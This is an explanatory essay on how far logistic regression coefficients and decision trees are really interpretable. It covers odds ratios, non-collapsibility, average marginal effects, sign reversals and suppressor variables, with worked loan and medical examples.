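# Do logistic regression coefficients and decision trees give real understanding?

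## What does it mean to call a logistic regression or a decision tree interpretable?

Logistic regression and decision trees are standard methods for predicting an outcome from recorded facts about a case, called input features. Lenders use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and medical researchers use them to estimate whether a patient will survive. Both belong to supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. Statisticians and computer scientists commonly call both models interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can look at the finished model and see how it gets from the features to the prediction. They contrast the two with "black boxes" such as neural networks, which can contain billions of internal numbers, too many for anyone to read through.

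Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace regression back to Gauss and Legendre at the start of the nineteenth century, and rule-based learning, which includes decision trees, to the middle of the twentieth. Interpretability became a busy research field only around 2015, and researchers still haven't agreed on what the word means.

### How the two models compute a prediction

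Take an invented case. A lender wants the probability that an applicant will default on a loan, and records three features: the number of payments the applicant missed in the past two years, the percentage of their credit limit they have used, and their yearly income in thousands of dollars. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient (many authors say "weight"), and adds up the results together with a constant, the intercept:

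$$z = -1.0 + 0.7 \times \text{missed} + 0.02 \times \text{used} - 0.06 \times \text{income}$$

The sum z can come out as any number, positive or negative. To get a probability between 0 and 1, the model passes z through the logistic function, also called the sigmoid after its S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

An applicant with two missed payments, 60% of the limit used and an income of 40 thousand gets z = −1.0 + 1.4 + 1.2 − 2.4 = −0.8, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.31. If the lender rejects everyone whose estimated risk is above 25%, this applicant gets no loan. Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* also solves the formula for z. The result is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of default and 1−p is the probability of repayment. Logistic regression is a weighted sum on this log-odds scale.

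A decision tree has no weighted sum. It is a set of yes/no tests, and the answer to each test determines which test comes next. A tree for the same lender might look like this:

- Two or more missed payments?
  - Yes: more than 50% of the credit limit used?
    - Yes: 35% risk of default
    - No: 15% risk
  - No: income below 25 thousand?
    - Yes: 12% risk
    - No: 4% risk

Each node is a test, each branch is an answer, and each leaf at the end of a path is a prediction. The prediction is normally the share of past borrowers with those answers who defaulted. The applicant above answers yes twice, reaches the 35% leaf and again gets no loan.

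The two models give similar estimates for this person, but those estimates change differently when the person's features change. A third missed payment would raise the logistic regression's estimate from 31% to about 48% and leave the tree's at 35%. An income of 60 thousand instead of 40 would lower the logistic regression's estimate to 12% and leave the tree's unchanged, because no test on that path involves income. The logistic regression's log-odds form a flat surface over the space of features, with the same slope everywhere, while the tree divides that space into boxes and assigns one constant to each. The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, thinks that people grasp these two shapes so differently that the models are two separate paradigms of interpretability, even though the literature usually mentions them together.

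### Why people find them readable

In the loan formula, the plus sign in front of 0.7 seems to show that risk rises with missed payments, and the minus sign in front of 0.06 seems to show that risk falls as income rises. The path through the tree seems to show that the lender turned the applicant down because they had missed two payments and used more than half of their limit, and a clerk could put that reason in a letter.

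In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) wrote, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+," but he gave them only a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of about a hundred trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He wrote that statisticians like logistic regression because its weights indicate how much each variable matters and so give a simple picture of how the inputs affect the outcome. Much of his article, however, attacks colleagues for believing that picture too easily.

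Current surveys repeat this view almost unchanged. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, place decision trees, linear models and rule sets in the most interpretable family. They say that a coefficient's sign gives the direction of a feature's influence and its magnitude gives the degree, and that one explains a tree's prediction "simply by tracing the decision path". They add that a linear model is harder to interpret when its features are correlated or meaningless, or when the model is very large. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) lists decision trees and linear regression as interpretable by design. The course notes *Advantages and Disadvantages of Trees* call trees even easier to explain than linear regression, and mention a belief that trees resemble human decision-making.

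FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and has given interpretability as one reason.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

That detail about FICO comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), in which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from explanations added after the model produces its output, and he identified three versions of transparency.

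He called the strictest of these simulatability. A model has it if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan formula easily meets this standard. So does a credit score in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025), written out as instructions to the customer. Applicants start with 1.625 if they are employed and 0 if they are not. They add 0.029 for each year of age, round their income to the nearest 1,000, count the zeros in that figure and add 0.320 for each zero. Anyone above 2.246 gets credit. The rule is short enough that a stranger can try out cases in a minute or two, and may notice that a higher income can lower the score. A 34-year-old with no job and an income of 30,000 scores 2.266 and gets credit. On 31,000 the same person has one zero fewer, scores 1.946 and gets none.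 Counting zeros is presumably a rough stand-in for the logarithm of income.

For trees, simulatability can mean being able to follow one path or the whole tree, and the size of the whole tree can grow much faster than the length of any one path. A full tree ten tests deep contains 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves, but each applicant goes through only ten tests. A person can therefore easily retrace a single refusal but would struggle to hold the lender's entire policy in mind.

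Lipton's second sense, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation by itself, even if nobody can take in the whole model. For example, a tree node might correspond to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a linear model, a coefficient might describe the strength of association between a feature and the outcome. Such explanations work only if the features themselves are understandable. Suppose the lender replaces income with a score that a data broker computes from four hundred undisclosed variables. The arithmetic is no harder, so the model remains simulatable, but nobody can say what the score stands for.

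Algorithmic transparency, the third sense, concerns the training procedure. Lipton pointed out that for linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface, meaning the model's error at every setting of its coefficients, and can prove that training will reach a unique solution even on a dataset nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks had no comparable guarantee. Logistic regression has the guarantee except in a case that *Logistic Regression* describes. If one feature perfectly separates the defaulters from the repayers, its best coefficient is infinite and training never settles on a value unless the analyst penalises large coefficients. Trees have a weaker claim to algorithmic transparency because the usual algorithms pick tests greedily from the top down and often miss the best tree overall.

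Once these senses are separated, the usual ranking of models by interpretability no longer holds automatically. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He had made the point more informally in KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, using a logistic regression that predicts diabetes. With a few features, a sentence about sugar intake and exercise describes the model reasonably well. With a million features and the evidence spread thinly across them, a sentence about the most prominent few would omit most of what produced the prediction. The programmer Julia Evans describes the same problem in *Looking inside machine learning black boxes*. She recalls how pleasant it was to work with a logistic regression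 of twenty inputs, "20 numbers which you can look at by hand", and adds that people also build them with millions of inputs and then struggle to understand what they do.

A tiny neural network with the lender's three features and two hidden units (intermediate sums used to compute the output) has eleven parameters. A patient person could work through it with a calculator, which nobody could do for a regression on a million features. But the eleven parameters have no separate meanings in terms of loans, because each feature affects the output through both hidden units, where it is combined with the other features. The small network is therefore more simulatable than the large regression but less decomposable, at least if the regression's features have meanings.

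Räz has a fair reply to the point about size: every kind of model gets harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows, so the problem is not specific to linear models, and with the same number of features, logistic regression still looks easier to read. Lipton's best answer is that the features differ in practice. To match the accuracy of a neural network working on raw data, a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs, and it then loses the decomposability that made it appealing. He cited a case from his own work on clinical records. Both can be right, because Lipton is describing the models people deploy, while Räz is comparing model classes with all else held constant.

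### The function, the fitting and the world

Lipton's senses distinguish ways of understanding a model. Readers of the loan formula may also want to understand different things, and the formula is not equally informative about all of them. Räz distinguishes understanding the function that a trained model computes, understanding how training produced the model, and using the model to understand something about the world that the data came from. A second work by Räz, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), describes a chain: a system in the world, a dataset sampled from it, a function that approximates the pattern in the dataset, a model that computes the function, and a procedure that optimises the model. The later sections test whether logistic regressions and trees give understanding of three targets from this chain: the function, the fitting and the world.

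Simple models do best at helping people understand the function they compute. Anyone with the loan formula can work out what it returns for any applicant, real or hypothetical, and can answer what-if questions exactly. Räz argues that this kind of understanding comes first, because people need to know to some extent what a model does before they can sensibly ask why it behaves that way or whether its behaviour matches reality.

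The training data and the fitting procedure determine why the coefficient on missed payments is 0.7 rather than 0.4, or why the tree splits at 50% of the credit limit. The finished formula doesn't show this, and it looks the same whether ten thousand loans support it or fifty. For example, Molnar's chapter includes a logistic regression that predicts whether a Chinstrap penguin is female, and it gives penguins of regular body mass a coefficient of 0.65 compared with light ones. That number describes the function exactly, but its standard error, which measures how much such an estimate would vary from sample to sample, is 1.25, so the data provide little evidence that the coefficient should even be positive. Trees can also depend heavily on the sample, and Breiman found that dropping a random 2–3% of the training cases could give him a quite different tree.

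A person can understand a model's function perfectly without understanding the risk it estimates. Suppose the card company increases by half the credit limit of the applicant whom both models turned down. The applicant's debt and income stay the same, but the share of the limit they have used falls from 60% to 40%. The logistic regression's estimate drops from 31% to 23% and the tree's from 35% to 15%, and the lender now approves the loan. Lipton described this as a known way to improve a real credit rating without changing the underlying ability to pay. Someone who understands the function can predict that it will work. But they need to know something about debt that the formula doesn't contain to see that the lender's actual risk hasn't changed.

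Physicists have made the same distinction in different terms. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) reserve "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure with existing knowledge of the subject. They note that Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant. Similarly, the loan formula would be as readable with −0.7 in place of 0.7, although any loan officer would object to it. Gambhir and colleagues allow that shallow trees and simple linear models may have both properties when their parameters have meaning in the subject, but they regard interpretability without explainability as relatively common.

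Breiman's rule for data models was that "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism." He had seen people mistake the first for the second. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal cases, grew a large decision tree on Colorado court records, and explained it to an assembly of the state's judges. One split separated District N, where cases took longer, from the other districts. Breiman didn't comment on that split, but on his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had read the tree correctly, since cases in District N did take longer, but the split could not show whether the cause was idle judges, a heavier caseload, a shortage of prosecutors or a run of complicated trials.

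## What does the size of a logistic regression coefficient tell you?

In the lender's formula, missed payments have a coefficient of 0.7, so one more missed payment adds 0.7 to the log-odds of default. That figure is exact, but because hardly anyone thinks in log-odds, analysts usually convert the coefficient into an odds ratio before interpreting it.

### From the coefficient to the odds ratio

The odds of default are the ratio p/(1−p) inside the log-odds. A risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one default for every four repayments. With β for the coefficients and x for the features, the model is:

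$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\beta_0} \times e^{\beta_1 x_1} \times e^{\beta_2 x_2} \times \dots$$

Now raise the first feature by one unit and hold the others fixed. Its factor grows from $e^{\beta_1 x_1}$ to $e^{\beta_1 (x_1+1)}$, and all the other factors cancel when we divide the new odds by the old:

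$$\frac{\text{odds at } x_1+1}{\text{odds at } x_1} = e^{\beta_1}$$

The exponential of a feature's coefficient is its odds ratio. For missed payments it is $e^{0.7} \approx 2.01$, so each missed payment doubles the odds of default. For income it is $e^{-0.06} \approx 0.94$, so each extra thousand dollars lowers the odds by about 6%. *A New Look at the Odds Ratio in Logistic Regression* (2025) points out that the exponential of the intercept is an odds, not an odds ratio. Here it is 0.37, the odds of default for someone whose features are all zero.

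The odds ratio is the same for every applicant, but the change in probability depends on the applicant's starting risk. A missed payment that doubles the odds raises one applicant's risk from 2% to 3.9%, another's from 31% to 48%, and a third's from 90% to 95%. The slope of the probability curve is β × p × (1−p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals β/4. Dividing a coefficient by four therefore gives an upper limit on how much a one-unit change can alter anyone's probability. For missed payments, the limit is 17.5 percentage points.

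Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate the problem with two people and a coefficient of 1.61, which is an odds ratio of 5. Alice has a risk of 0.10 and Bob a risk of 0.25, and anyone at 0.5 or above counts as high-risk. A one-unit rise in the feature multiplies each person's odds by 5. Alice's odds go from 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 to 0.556, which gives a risk of 0.556/1.556 = 0.357. Bob's odds go from 0.333 to 1.667, which gives a risk of 0.625. With the same coefficient, the same rise makes Bob high-risk but not Alice, and neither can see this without doing the arithmetic.

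An odds ratio of 5 multiplies the risk by less than 5, though people often mistake it for five times the risk. Alice's risk grows by a factor of 3.6 and Bob's by 2.5. The factor is close to 5 only when the starting risk is small. For example, someone at 1% would go to 4.8%.

Some recent papers warn that a coefficient does not correspond to a fixed change in probability. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), which includes this warning, uses logistic regression to study which features of a financial question predict whether a language model answers it correctly. The coefficient on the number of reasoning steps is 0.332, an odds ratio of 1.39. A 39% rise in the odds increases the probability of a correct answer from 50% to 58%, but from 90% only to 93%. Other papers leave readers to convert coefficients into probabilities. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025)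 calls logistic regression inherently interpretable and reports that disfluent speech adds 2.16 to the log-odds that a model will assign the label "Dementia" instead of "Healthy". That would raise a probability of 10% to about 49%, and one of 50% to about 90%.

### Can practitioners judge the size by eye?

Dervovic and his colleagues at the bank JP Morgan tested AI researchers and practitioners there. They invited 101 people, of whom 46 replied, and analysed the answers of the 36 who had successfully completed the training questions and answered more than 35% of the scenarios. Earlier experiments of this kind had used linear models, which are easier to interpret because they have no sigmoid.

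In each of the six test scenarios, participants saw the model's intercept and two coefficients, the values of the two features, and the model's output. One feature's value then changed. In the direction task, participants predicted whether the output would rise or fall. In the magnitude task, they chose the size of the change from about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, or answered "don't know". They did both tasks for a logistic regression and for a linear approximation of it.

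In one scenario, the logistic regression's output was 0.088, and the first feature, which had a coefficient of 0.301, rose by 3.455. The coefficient is positive, so the output rises, which answers the direction task. For the magnitude, the log-odds rise by 0.301 × 3.455 = 1.04, which takes the output from 0.088 to 0.214, a change of 0.126. In another scenario, the same feature of the same model rose by the same amount, but the output started at 0.686 and rose by 0.175. The closest options are 0.1 in the first scenario and 0.2 in the second.

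Participants were much better at judging the direction of a change than its size. When asked about size in a logistic regression, they most often answered "don't know". Wrong answers were the next most common, and only a few were right. With the linear version, most answers were right. The success rate was higher with the linear version than with the logistic regression, by 3 to 16 percentage points for direction and 23 to 50 points for size (95% confidence intervals). Thirteen participants found the linear version easier, one preferred the logistic regression, and most said neither was easier.

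The magnitude result is large, but the study made the logistic regressions harder to read than usual. The researchers didn't tell participants the type of model, so they had to guess from three training scenarios how the coefficients produced the output. Someone who knows that a model is a logistic regression can calculate the answer. The questionnaire also advised participants to let intuition guide them, though it allowed calculators. The answer options suited the linear version. In all three scenarios built on the coefficients above, the linear model's output changed by 0.20, which was one of the options, while the logistic changes fell between options. The participants were also volunteers from a single firm.

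So the study is decent evidence that people with relevant experience misjudge these sizes by eye. It doesn't show that they would fail with pencil and paper, which Lipton's definition of simulatability allows. But someone who only glances at the coefficients learns the direction of an effect and little about its size.

### Linearised additive models

The linear version in the study is the remedy that Dervovic and colleagues propose, a linearised additive model. It keeps the weighted sum z of a trained logistic regression and replaces the S-curve with three straight pieces, flat at 0, sloping upwards, and flat at 1:

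$$p_{\text{lin}} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2 \times 2.5996}\right)\right)$$

They proved that 2.5996 gives the smallest squared error of any such three-piece approximation to the sigmoid, weighting all values of z equally. Without retraining the model, you can divide each coefficient by about 5.2 to get the change in probability per unit, for everyone whose approximated risk stays between 0 and 1. In the loan formula, a missed payment adds 13.5 percentage points. The applicant with two missed payments has a 35% risk under the approximation and 31% under the logistic model. A third missed payment raises the risk to 48% under both.

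For Alice and Bob, 1.61 becomes 0.31. The paper adds this to their original risks and gets 0.41 and 0.56. Strictly, the linearised model starts from slightly different risks, so Alice goes from 0.08 to 0.39 and Bob from 0.29 to 0.60. Either way, only Bob becomes high-risk.

The team measured how much accuracy linearising loses on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets, 13 of which were slices of a single collection of loans. They first looked at AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter above a randomly chosen repayer. Linearising did not measurably lower the AUC of plain logistic regression, and it lowered the AUC of two more flexible additive models by 0.003. These results are unsurprising, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, and the linear version preserves that order except where it rounds risks to 0 or 1. Also, on seven of the datasets, plain logistic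 regression had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, so it had no ranking accuracy to lose.

Calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, worsened slightly more. The average gap grew by roughly 0.005 and the worst gap by roughly 0.03. The main problem is at the extremes, where the linearised model turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. On the loan slices, the linearised versions of the flexible models gave around 80% of borrowers a risk of exactly 0 or 1. A lender that charges more for a 6% risk than for a 1% risk couldn't use such a model to set prices.

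### Units, standardisation and penalties

A coefficient is a change per unit of an input, so changing the unit changes the coefficient's size without changing any prediction. The lender's income coefficient is −0.06 per thousand dollars, and would be −0.00006 if the lender recorded income in dollars. The coefficient on the used share of the credit limit is 0.02 per percentage point, and would be 2.0, the largest in the formula, if the lender recorded the share as a fraction.

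The same caution applies to the language-model regression in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*. The coefficient for whether a question requires a comparison is −1.334, four times the size of the coefficient for reasoning steps. But the comparison feature can only be 0 or 1, while a question can have several steps, and four extra steps add 1.33, about enough to cancel the effect of a comparison.

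Analysts often make coefficients comparable by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the feature varies in the data. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, does this with a linear model of the wages of 534 American workers in 1985. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient. After scaling, age, experience and education have the largest, because they vary over many years while union membership is either 0 or 1. But a scaled coefficient depends on the sample as well as the formula. If the lender applied the same formula to a town where everyone had a similar income, the scaled coefficient for income would be close to zero.

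The wage model in the guide predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so its education coefficient of 0.055 means that each extra year of education multiplies the predicted wage by $10^{0.055}$, a rise of about 13%. The guide itself mistakenly describes the coefficient as an extra 0.055 dollars an hour for each year. Reading a log-odds coefficient as a change in probability is the same kind of error.

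Regularisation also changes the sizes of coefficients. It adds a penalty for large coefficients to the error that training minimises, so that the fit depends less on chance patterns in the sample. Ridge regularisation penalises the squares of the coefficients, while lasso penalises their absolute values and can set some coefficients to exactly zero. In the wage example, ridge reduced the influence of age and experience and reversed the sign on age, but the predictions stayed about as good. Readers may not know that a model was fitted with a penalty. Scikit-learn applies one by default, according to its *LogisticRegression* page, and a user on GitHub complained that this was "not at all obvious to people coming from other libraries". Two analysts can therefore use different software on the same loan data and publish different coefficients.

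In a penalised model, the choice of unit also affects the predictions. A coefficient of −0.06 per thousand dollars of income is equivalent to −6 per hundred thousand dollars, but a ridge penalty shrinks the −6 much more. Analysts therefore usually standardise features before fitting a penalised model.

### Adding an unrelated feature changes the coefficient

Even with fixed units and no penalty, the size of a coefficient depends on which other features the model includes. In logistic regression, leaving out a feature systematically changes the other features' coefficients even if it is unrelated to them, which doesn't happen in linear regression. The sociologist Carina Mood (2010) argued that most of her colleagues had overlooked this.

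Suppose a trial assigns a drug to patients by coin toss. Half the patients have a severe form of the disease and a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. The other half have a mild form and a 50% chance. In both groups, the drug multiplies the odds of recovery by 5.

| Patients | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 35.7% | 25.7 points | 5 |
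| Mild | 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 points | 5 |
| All | 30% | 59.5% | 29.5 points | 3.43 |

The bottom row averages the recovery rates, since the groups are equally large. The odds of recovery are 0.3/0.7 = 0.429 without the drug and 0.595/0.405 = 1.47 with it, and their ratio is 3.43. A logistic regression that includes severity gives the drug a coefficient of 1.61, and one that omits severity gives it 1.23. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. The pooled odds ratio doesn't lie between the odds ratios of the groups, and *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) proves that a population's odds ratio need not be any weighted average of the odds ratios in its subgroups. The pooled difference in recovery rates, by contrast, is 29.5 percentage points, which is the average of the group differences, 25.7 and 33.3.

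Confounding cannot explain the gap, because the coin toss makes severe cases equally common with and without the drug. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) points out that teachers often tell students to detect confounding by checking whether an estimate changes when they adjust for another variable. With odds ratios, the estimate can change even when there is no confounding.

This happens because patients with different baseline risks sit on different parts of the sigmoid, and averaging their probabilities produces a flatter curve than either group has. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows that the average curve gets flatter as the baseline risks differ more. If 1% of severe cases and 59% of mild cases recovered without the drug, the overall rate without it would still be 30%, but the pooled odds ratio would fall to 2.01. Non-collapsibility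 can't create an effect where none exists, however. If the drug does nothing in either group, the odds ratio is 1 both within each group and when pooled, as *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) notes.

Mood explains the effect through a hidden score. Imagine that each person has a propensity made up of the weighted features plus random noise, and that the outcome happens when the propensity is above zero. Logistic regression fixes the variance of the noise at 3.29. If the analyst omits a feature $x_2$ that affects the outcome, its influence joins the noise, and the other coefficients shrink to keep the noise at its fixed size. For a feature $x_1$ that is unrelated to $x_2$, the fitted coefficient is roughly

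$$b_1 \approx \beta_1 \sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29 + \beta_2^2\, \text{var}(x_2)}}$$

She checked this with 1,000 simulated datasets for each case, where the true coefficient was 1 and $x_2$ had a variance of 1. When the omitted feature had a coefficient of 0.5, the average estimate was 0.95. When it had a coefficient of 2, the average estimate was 0.61, below the 0.67 that the formula predicts.

Suppose one lender's model gives missed payments a coefficient of 0.7 and another lender's gives them 0.5. Each coefficient correctly describes its own model, but the difference doesn't show that missed payments are a stronger sign of default among the first lender's customers. The first lender may have recorded more of the other things that predict default. The same problem affects comparisons between countries, years, or men and women, even when the models contain the same features, because the features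 left out may matter more in one group than in the other.

Comparing a coefficient between two models fitted to the same people is also risky, but less so when it moves towards zero. Adding an unrelated feature can only push a coefficient away from zero, so if the coefficient moves towards zero, the two features must be related. If it doesn't change, they may still be related, because their relationship may have pulled the coefficient towards zero as much as adding the feature pushed it away. Mood considers comparisons of direction and relative size within a single model safe from this problem.

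Maarten Buis replied to Mood in a 2015 talk, *Logistic Regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*, and traced the criticism to the idea of a hidden propensity with an arbitrary scale. The drug table contains only probabilities, and the odds ratio still falls from 5 to 3.43, so the drop doesn't depend on a hidden propensity. Whether to call the smaller number biased does depend on one, and someone may well doubt that loan defaults have one. Mood grants that neither number is wrong. The odds ratio is 5 for patients of known severity and 3.43 for the trial population as a whole.

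### Average marginal effects

The standard remedy is to report effects on the probability. The average marginal effect of a feature takes the slope of the probability curve at each person's predicted risk and averages these slopes over all n people in the data:

$$\text{AME}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_j\, p_i (1-p_i)$$

For a yes/no feature such as the drug, analysts usually average the difference between the predicted probabilities with and without it instead. In the trial, this average is 29.5 percentage points whether or not the model includes severity. Mood found the same stability in artificial data with two unrelated features. Adding the second feature raised the odds ratio of the first from 1.87 to 2.73, while its average marginal effect went from 0.143 to 0.142. In a 2017 follow-up to *Logistic Regression*, she reported that many researchers had changed how they present their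 results.

The average marginal effect still changes if the analyst omits a feature related to the one of interest, and it also depends on how common the outcome is. In a second artificial dataset, Mood kept the underlying coefficients the same but made the outcome rarer, at 14% instead of 50%. The full model again gave the first feature a coefficient of 1.00, but its average marginal effect fell from 0.142 to 0.078. Two groups with the same coefficient can therefore have different average marginal effects just because their baseline risks differ.

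The formula also uses slopes, which can differ greatly from the effect of a whole unit when the coefficient is large. Alice's slope is 1.61 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.145, but a full unit raises her risk by 0.257. An analyst who only wants the average can use an ordinary linear regression on outcomes coded 0 and 1. Mood showed that this gives practically the same number, although it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

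Above all, an average may not describe any individual. One more unit raises Alice's risk by 26 points and Bob's by 38, an average of 32. Mood's advice was often to report two figures, one averaged over the population and one for people with specified characteristics.

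## When does the sign of a coefficient mislead?

The sign of a logistic regression coefficient correctly shows whether the prediction rises or falls when one feature increases and the others stay fixed. It looks like the safest part of the model to read, because the practitioners at JP Morgan judged the direction of a change far better than its size, and in Mood's simulations the omitted features shrank coefficients without reversing them. But people often take a minus sign to mean that cases with more of the feature have the outcome less often, and that can be false.

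### How a positive relationship gets a negative coefficient

Suppose the lender sorts 2,000 past borrowers by how many credit cards they had and how much they owed in total.

| | Low debt | High debt | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cards | 20% of 800 defaulted | 60% of 200 defaulted | 28% of 1,000 |
| Many cards | 10% of 200 defaulted | 40% of 800 defaulted | 34% of 1,000 |

Borrowers with many cards defaulted more often than borrowers with few, and a logistic regression with cards as its only feature has a coefficient of +0.28 for cards. If the lender adds debt to the model, that coefficient becomes −0.81, because at either level of debt the odds of default for borrowers with many cards were 4/9 of the odds for borrowers with few. Both coefficients are correct, but the first compares all borrowers with many cards to all borrowers with few, while the second compares borrowers who owe similar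 amounts. Borrowers with many cards defaulted more often overall only because 80% of them had high debt, against 20% of the others.

For a linear regression with two features there is a formula that shows when this happens. Standardise the outcome and both features, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the features' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. The first coefficient is then:

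$$b_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_{12}\,r_2}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

If r₁ = 0.3, r₂ = 0.6 and r₁₂ = 0.7, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12 and the denominator is 0.51. The first feature's coefficient, b₁, is therefore about −0.24, even though that feature and the outcome are positively correlated. The second feature's coefficient is about 0.76. If the first feature were related to the outcome only through its correlation with the second, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Its coefficient is negative because its actual correlation is only 0.3.

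When all three correlations are positive, the weaker feature's coefficient is negative whenever r₁₂ exceeds r₁/r₂, which is 0.5 here. Correlations of that size are common in data about people.

Logistic regression has no such formula, because software has to search for the coefficients step by step. There is a close equivalent in one special case, where the features follow normal distributions with the same spread and the same correlations among defaulters as among repayers. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes, logistic regression then points in the same direction as a classical method that multiplies the differences between the group averages by the inverse of the covariance within the groups. For two features with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, this gives:

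$$b_1 = \frac{d_1 - \rho\, d_2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

Here d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the average defaulter and the average repayer, and ρ is the correlation within each group. The coefficient reverses under the same kind of condition as before. Few real features are normally distributed, so for most logistic regressions the formula is only a guide to when a reversal is likely. Reversal doesn't require normality, since it also occurs in the card table, which contains only yes/no features and which the logistic regression fits exactly.

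### Suppressors

A feature can even get a large coefficient when it has no relationship with the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first channel picks up the brain signal s that the researchers want, plus a disturbance d such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

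$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s perfectly, so the right weights are +1 and −1. The second channel gets a weight as large as the first's, though it contains none of the signal. Such a feature is called a suppressor. The heartbeat and the brain signal are unrelated, so the minus sign doesn't mean that the heart beats more weakly when the brain signal is strong.

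A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than the informative feature's. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the classifier has to detect, and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so this time adding the channels cancels the noise.

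The two-feature formula shows why suppressors are hard to avoid. If r₁ is zero, b₁ is −r₁₂r₂/(1 − r₁₂²), which is zero only if the features are uncorrelated with each other or the second feature is also uncorrelated with the outcome. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* applies this to the best-known puzzle about reversals. In Simpson's example, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died, but the treatment gets a non-zero coefficient once the regression includes the patients' sex.

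Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a medical case. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simplified model, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, whatever they had for breakfast. These numbers imply an exact logistic regression:

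$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -43.7 + 0.4 \times \text{glucose} - 0.16 \times \text{carbohydrate}$$

In the model, a glucose reading of 130 after a breakfast with 30 grams of carbohydrate means a 97% probability of diabetes. The same reading after 90 grams means 0.2%, because the breakfast accounts for most of the glucose. The negative coefficient for carbohydrate is therefore correct, but someone who saw only the minus sign might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

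### Weights that extract a signal and patterns that show where it is

Haufe and colleagues were worried about brain researchers who took a large classifier weight on a channel as evidence that the brain region under it was involved in the task. In their hypothetical example, a surgeon who used a map of these weights to decide where to cut might remove tissue unrelated to the task and miss the tissue that was involved.

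The coefficients of a linear or logistic regression are an extraction filter, a set of weights that recovers a signal from the channels. An activation pattern shows how strongly, and in which direction, the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel the noise at the same time, so nobody can tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose. The filter is what matters for a device that lets a paralysed patient control a computer, but a surgeon needs the activation pattern to see where the signal appears.

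For a linear model there is a simple conversion. The pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the model's output:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \text{Cov}(x, \hat{s})$$

Here w is the vector of weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features, and ŝ is the output, which for a logistic regression is the sum on the log-odds scale. In the heartbeat example the weights (1, −1) become the pattern (1, 0), and in the diabetes example the entry for carbohydrate becomes exactly zero. Filter and pattern are proportional for every signal only if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Standardisation makes the variances equal but does not remove correlations. Haufe and colleagues say that the channels in brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated, and the features in most data about borrowers or patients are correlated too.

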